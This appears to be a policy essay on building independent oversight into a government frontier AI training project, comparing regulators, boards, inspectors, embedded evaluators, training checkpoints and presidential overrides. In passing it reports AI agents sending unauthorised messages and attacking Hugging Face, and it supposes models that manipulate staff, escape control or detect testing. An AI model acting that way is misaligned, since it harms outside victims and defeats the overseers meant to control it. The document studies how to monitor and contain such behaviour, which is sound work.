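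This makes outside oversight more practical, though Belfield acknowledges that his argument would weaken if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many smaller sites. He proposes that governments enforce safety rules by denying chips to companies that do not comply. That would be a powerful threat to a company, but a government is unlikely to deny chips to its own project.

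### The nationalisation debate

The US government might be able to centralise frontier training without seizing any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. If a national project took most of the advanced chips, private frontier training could become impossible even if the companies stayed privately owned. She says this reading of the law is disputed, especially if the President acted without Congress or the courts. Centralising training this way would also change who scrutinised frontier AI, because the companies would become contractors and could claim some of the government's legal protections.

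Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what a safer centralised project would need, because she worries that a careless one could damage national security more than the present system does. She takes no position on whether to centralise. She thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing case that those models are safe, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. She would therefore leave the final decision on major steps to a board with binding authority, which Congress would have to create.

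Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic about a national project, because it would still be racing. The disagreement is largely about whether an institution inside such a project could stop it in practice. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have the legal power to stop the project, but DOE's history suggests that this power helps only if its members keep their seats and the President accepts their decisions.

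Kalash's warning about governments that regulate companies they also own and buy from applies well before nationalisation. If he is right, scrutiny could weaken gradually as the government bought shares, signed contracts and supplied computing, with no single decision to prompt Congress to create a new overseer. His proposed firewalls would help keep these roles apart while companies still trained the models, but they would be much harder to maintain if one department ran both the training and the safety checks.

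Belfield proposes a middle course between national control and private development, in which the United States and its allies gradually bring frontier training into a joint public-private project, starting with a pilot. He argues that this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or by a single country, and less likely to provoke rivals. He expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build, which may be too slow if AI keeps advancing at its present rate.

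An allied project could also solve part of the scrutiny problem. Each government would answer to different voters and could send its own experts, so the US President could not dismiss everyone responsible for safety. Allies that depended on American chips and models might still hesitate to object, and the dispute over UK AISI's access suggests that Washington could easily leave them out. A partner that had helped pay for the project and hosted some of its computers would be harder to exclude.

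## Ways to build independent oversight into a government project

A joint project with US allies would have some overseers the President could not dismiss. In a purely American project, Congress would have to create that independence by law. GAO has worked on the same problem at DOE since 1977, when it began arguing for an independent safety office inside the agency that ran the nuclear sites.

### The GAO test

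GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) lists five elements of effective oversight:

- **Independence:** the overseer is "structurally distinct and separate" from the offices that carry out the mission, so their managers cannot interfere.
- **Technical expertise:** it has enough staff who can make sound safety assessments.
- **Reviews that lead to action:** it reviews facilities often enough to know whether they comply, and can require the responsible offices to deal with its findings.
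- **Enforcement authority:** it has enough power to make facilities follow the safety rules.
- **Public access:** it publishes its reports, so the people most affected can learn about a facility.

GAO based the list on one from 1987, when Congress was considering what became the DNFSB, and added enforcement in 2008. It then used the list to assess the Office of Health, Safety and Security, DOE's internal safety overseer at the time, and found that the office did not fully meet any of the five elements.

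The office was separate from the programmes it oversaw, but it had no staff at the sites and did not take part in approving safety analyses for new high-hazard facilities. It did not know that 31 of DOE's 205 high-hazard facilities lacked a safety analysis that met 2001 requirements. Two of the five critical nuclear safety posts in its enforcement branch were vacant. DOE disagreed with GAO's conclusions but generally agreed with three of its five recommendations.

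The test does not cover how long an overseer will last. Even a body that met all five elements could later lose most of its members, as the DNFSB did more than 30 years after Congress created it.

### A licensing regulator

Congress could require a licence for large training runs and apply the rule expressly to federal agencies and their contractors. The law would have to name them, because courts usually presume that the word "person" excludes the government. Section 202 of the 1974 Act expressly subjected a few DOE nuclear facilities to NRC licensing, but it defined some of them by their purpose, which let DOE's predecessor keep its waste tanks outside the NRC's authority. An AI law could avoid that problem by requiring a licence above a set amount of computing power, whatever the developer says the model is for.

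This is the most expensive design. An AI regulator would probably need much less than the $150 million to $200 million a year once estimated for NRC regulation of DOE, since it would oversee a few training runs rather than thousands of facilities. But it would have to hire scarce experts and get them security clearances.

A licensing regulator fails when the government lets projects bypass it or replaces its members, and the White House has done both to the NRC since 2025. Fines would have little effect on a government project, so the power to suspend a licence would matter more.

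Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, has suggested a comprehensive AI law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, also recommends using DOE's laboratories to develop AI, but does not propose a separate regulator for them. The 1954 Act is a poor model in this respect, because it had the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear energy.

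### An advisory board that the project must answer

An advisory board can inspect a project and make formal recommendations, and the head of the project must accept or reject each one in writing. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), the precedent for this approach, has cost far less than a licensing regulator would.

The board's weakness is that DOE can accept a recommendation and then take many years to carry it out, as it has with the plutonium building at Los Alamos. An AI project could finish a model long before it had dealt with the board's advice. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the project to pause until it had answered any recommendation about an urgent danger, though the project could still reject the advice.

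### Inspectors from another agency

Agencies can inspect each other's facilities. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run it jointly, and both own laboratories that it regulates.

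In 2012 CDC and APHIS, an agency of the Agriculture Department, agreed that an APHIS inspector would lead every inspection of a CDC laboratory. In 2015 they added that CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories that year, including one of a laboratory that APHIS itself owned. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also continued to take part in inspections of CDC laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases.

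The programme may also have treated its parent departments more leniently. Another report, *High-Containment Laboratories*, found that the programme referred incidents at various laboratories for investigation when staff had failed to inactivate pathogens completely. It did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at the Department of Health and Human Services, to which CDC belongs. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an independent inspector should refer cases like these.

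For AI, the Commerce Department's CAISI could inspect DOE's training runs. This would be cheap and quick to set up because CAISI already tests models. It would work better if DOE did not inspect any of CAISI's work in return, since agencies that inspect each other have a reason to be lenient. Congress should also put the arrangement into law, because officials are less likely to overlook a law than a memorandum. CAISI and DOE would still answer to the same President, who could tell CAISI to stop inspecting.

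### A regulator inside the defence ministry

Britain put a regulator inside its defence ministry after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to show it was safe to fly, had missed the danger. The review made 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer, and the government accepted 80 of them.

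The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. It regulates all three armed services. The inquiry wanted it to report to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants rather than to a service that needed the aircraft. In 2014, a panel that included Britain's civil aviation and workplace safety regulators, the US Army and a French military aviation body audited the authority. The panel found that the authority had implemented the inquiry's remaining recommendations, according to *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*, which includes comments on the result by the authority's own leaders.

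The authority then joined five other military safety regulators in a new Defence Safety Authority. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) promises it operational independence and sufficient resources. Its head is a military officer who reports through a senior civil servant but can go directly to the Secretary of State for Defence if the ministry is not dealing with a safety concern. The Secretary of State can amend the charter, so the authority's independence depends on the minister in charge of the armed forces.

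The Defence Safety Authority halted all crewed flying at one unit in the year to March 2026, according to its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026). DOE's internal overseer has no comparable power to shut down a facility. But the ministry is slow to correct problems. Open enforcement actions rose from 35 to 44 over the year, as the authority added 20 and closed 11. The authority also saw little collective response to its previous annual report from the ministry's senior safety committee, though the Royal Navy responded well to criticism of its submarine fleet.

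A regulator inside DOE or the Pentagon could work on classified projects from the start and would cost less than a new agency. It would be most useful against carelessness by a particular laboratory, and much less useful if the head of the department wanted to take the risk. Outside enforcement against the British ministry is also limited, because the civilian workplace regulator can censure it but not prosecute it.

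### Evaluators inside the project

Outside experts could also work inside an AI project. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

In a government project, the evaluators would need security clearances and daily access to training plans, logs and the model itself. They could notice problems that a visiting inspector would miss, such as the unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The NRC likewise stations inspectors at commercial nuclear plants. DOE once had independent safety staff at its own sites but removed them in 1999 because it considered them redundant and less effective than the programme offices. GAO disagreed, because those offices were also responsible for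 completing missions.

A small team of evaluators inside the project would cost little compared with a frontier training run. But people who work beside a project's staff every day may come to share their goals, so the evaluators should rotate. The project could also get rid of a critical evaluator by ending their contract or withdrawing their clearance. A separate body should therefore pay the evaluators, receive their reports and control their clearances. Even then, the evaluators could only report problems unless the law also let them stop work.

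### Contract terms that bind the operator

DOE could require safety measures in its contract with the company or university that runs a laboratory. The contract could oblige the operator to admit evaluators, report incidents within a day and stop training when an outside board tells it to. DOE could withhold part of the fee from an operator that broke these terms. DOE's authorisation agreements of the 1990s are a precedent.

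This is the fastest design to introduce because DOE would not need a new law. It could also bind an operator that a state law could not reach. The operator might ask for a higher fee or protection from liability in return.

Contract terms fail when both sides want to ignore them. If DOE wants the model by a certain date, it can waive a requirement, and the operator has little reason to object. The contract could prevent this by requiring an outside board's consent to any waiver. Contract terms also don't cover a laboratory where federal employees train the model.

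### How the designs compare

These scores are judgements about how well each design would work for an AI project that is at least partly classified.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Reviews that lead to action | Enforcement | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regulator | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Advisory board | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
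| Inspectors from another agency | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Regulator inside the ministry | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Embedded evaluators | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Contract terms | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |

Only a licensing regulator does well on both independence and enforcement, but it may learn about problems late. Embedded evaluators would learn about them early but could not stop them. Congress could combine the two by creating a small board with licensing powers and its own evaluators at the laboratory. DOE's contract could then require the operator to obey the board.

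The binding board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is similar. Its members would be appointed in much the same way as those of the DNFSB and the NRC. She would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategic questions, such as how to negotiate with a rival, to other officials. She admits that the two are not always easy to separate, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk the board accepts.

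### Checkpoints for a 10^26 FLOP training run

Suppose Congress has created such a board, with five members, and Argonne National Laboratory plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. Its computers perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second on this task, so the run will take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The board could control the project at five points, with deadlines such as these:

| Checkpoint | Who decides | Deadline |
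|---|---|---|
| Before training | Four of the board's five members | 21 days after a complete application |
| During training | Any technical employee or evaluator can start a pause, and a majority of the board can extend it | Board takes over within 24 hours |
| Before internal use | Four of five members, or a simple majority for uses that are easy to reverse | 10 days |
| Before release | Four of five members | 14 days |
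| After an incident | A majority of the board decides whether work can restart | Laboratory reports within 24 hours |

Before a training run, Argonne would submit a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests it should cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the security of the computers and the plans for testing. Because the model would not exist yet, much of the evidence would come from smaller models. The application should also specify which test results would make Argonne stop.

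Belfield would introduce this requirement gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. The approval requirement could apply to a government laboratory from the start, because the laboratory has no commercial secrets to protect from the board and its run uses public money.

The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, so the board's evaluators should repeat some of Argonne's tests themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that a separate team, rather than the people who want to proceed, estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

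**During training.** Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute measures improvements in algorithms as well as added computing power. She noted in 2025 that OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase.

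If Argonne had to report at 10^25 FLOP and at each doubling after that, its reports would fall on about days 6, 12, 23 and 46 of the run. If it reported at each quadrupling instead, they would fall only on about days 6 and 23, with none for the next five weeks. Even with reports at each doubling, the longest gap would be more than three weeks, so the board would also need weekly reports.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks any technical employee should be able to pause training, because junior staff may be the first to see a danger. The employee would call a designated official, who would stop the run. That official would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the pause within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. She accepts that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the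 project, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

A less urgent disagreement could go to a panel. The NRC uses three-person panels to review technical objections from its staff, ideally made up of experts from outside the objecting employee's chain of command.

Argonne's scientists would need approval before using the finished model, even if nobody else had access to it. The evidence for approval should include tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to make the model misbehave, and an account of what it could reach if it escaped its operators' control. The evaluators should also check whether the model can tell when it is being tested.

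The board could approve some uses and refuse others. For example, it might let the model suggest battery materials on an isolated network but not write code for its successor. Argonne would have to return to the board before giving the model internet access or much more computing power.

**Before release.** Giving a copy of the model to another agency, such as the Pentagon, should count as release, as should making it public. The receiving agency would have to accept the board's conditions and seek approval before training the model further. Independent testers would examine how outsiders could misuse the model. Belfield suggests that if the results were poor, a regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The board should be strictest about publishing the model's parameters, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

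A laboratory and its overseer could easily disagree about what counts as an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) usefully defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case. If Argonne had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, even a harmless message from one of them to an outside website would be an incident. OpenAI's agents did something similar in May 2026, well before they attacked Hugging Face.

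Under Ortega's proposal, a developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency can help contain the problem, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. He designed the scheme for private companies whose models are already public. For a government laboratory, the notice would have to go to the board rather than to DOE, and the board should also warn any outside victim.

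### The national security override

The law could let the President proceed in an emergency without the board's approval by personally signing a written order. In the order, the President should identify the run and the checkpoint, explain why waiting would harm national security, and list the safeguards that will replace the board's conditions. The law should not allow an order to excuse a step that the laboratory has already taken. US law has similar rules for covert action, which requires a written presidential finding that cannot be retroactive.

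The order should expire after 30 days. A one-year exemption, like those in the hazardous-waste law, could cover all of Argonne's 58-day run. With a 30-day limit, the President would have to sign again about halfway through, after seeing the reports from the first month. A renewal should require a new explanation, and a shortage of time or money caused by poor planning should not be a valid reason.

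The President would send each override order to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, along with the board's objections. The public would learn that an override existed, though perhaps not which project it covered. The override would apply only to the board's decision, so evaluators would keep their access and the laboratory would still have to report incidents. Congress could then check whether the President was right.

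Congress could not give a committee the power to cancel an override, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to reverse this kind of executive decision. It could instead limit overrides through the project's budget. For instance, money for a training run could become unavailable after a second override unless Congress voted to release it. Without a limit, overrides could become as routine as the annual exemptions for the Air Force site near Groom Lake.

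### Delay, leaks and scarce experts

Independent oversight could delay a project. In the Argonne example, the board could take up to 31 days to decide on training and then internal use, which is more than half the length of the run. A delay that long would matter in a close race with another country. But the board could do most of the first review while the laboratory prepared its data and computers, so the real delay might be nearer 10 days. Belfield points out that companies already plan frontier runs carefully and carry out only one or two a year.

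A failed safety case could cause a much longer delay, as Hastings-Woodhouse expects for very advanced models. Critics can fairly object that waiting might give a less careful country the lead. This disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and the override leaves the final decision to an elected President, who could not make it without Congress knowing.

The law must also specify what happens if the board misses a deadline. A better rule than automatic approval or refusal would keep the project waiting but let DOE ask a court to order a decision. Automatic approval would reward an administration for leaving the board short of staff, while automatic refusal would let the board block a project by doing nothing.

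To prevent leaks, evaluators should work on the laboratory's own computers and never take a copy of the model. An agency other than DOE should decide on their security clearances within a fixed time, so that DOE could not keep critics out by delaying their background checks.

Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. This could help the board detect a secret run at a weapons laboratory without seeing any classified data.

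The Defence Safety Authority considers the shortage of qualified people the most serious and persistent obstacle to better safety in the British armed forces. They would be even harder to find for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a successful research career would not be enough to qualify someone for the board. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and military testing organisations.

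The board would need to pay more than normal government salaries, and might borrow specialists for a year or two. Many of them will have worked for AI companies or expect to do so later. The board could require them to disclose these ties and stay out of decisions that affect a former employer. The pathogen programme faced a similar problem when its inspectors needed help from scientists at CDC and APHIS, and its officials tried to limit such requests.

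### Surviving a hostile administration

A President who objected to the board could try to dismiss its members, leave their seats empty, cut its budget or suppress its reports. A law that protected members from dismissal would probably not survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the board needs other defences.

The most useful defence is a rule that a project cannot proceed without the board's approval, even when the board has no quorum. When the DNFSB loses its members, DOE carries on with less supervision. Under this rule, an AI project whose board lost its members would have to stop or rely on repeated overrides, so a President who wanted the model would have a reason to fill the seats. Members should also stay on after their terms end until the Senate confirms a successor, which most DNFSB members can no longer do.

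A President could still nominate people who would approve anything, and the Senate might confirm them, particularly if the President's party controlled it. Congress could make this harder by requiring expertise in AI risk and asking the National Academy of Sciences for a list of qualified candidates, as it does for the DNFSB. The requirement for four votes out of five would also let two independent members block an approval. Another advantage of a board over a single administrator is that the federal law that lets Presidents appoint acting officials generally does not cover members of independent boards.

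**Funding.** The board should not depend on a yearly request from the White House. Congress could give it a fixed share of the project's budget, such as 1 per cent ($50 million for a $5 billion project), and forbid DOE to spend the rest until it had paid the board. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban can face prosecution under the Antideficiency Act. Because the board's income would grow with the project, the board might be reluctant to end it, so the law should guarantee the board a minimum budget for several years after a project stops.

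**Reporting lines.** The board should send its reports to the President and Congress at the same time, without needing White House approval. It should also publish the date and result of each vote, even for classified projects. The UK Ministry of Defence gives its safety regulator direct access to the minister, but that access helps little if the minister is the person taking the risk.

Some of the oversight should come from outside the executive branch. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. GAO could keep a small team with clearances at the laboratory and audit both the project and the board. GAO could not order the project to stop, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. But it could tell Congress if the board had stopped doing its job.

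Hastings-Woodhouse instead suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan. The inspector general could investigate the project full time and take complaints from its staff. This office would add expertise, but it would be easier to silence than GAO because the President could dismiss the inspector general.

Congress could also let outsiders sue if the project trained a model without approval or the board failed to publish a required notice. The government could still use the state secrets privilege to end a case about a classified model. Lawsuits would have a better chance if they concerned a fact the law required the board to publish, such as whether it had voted before training began.
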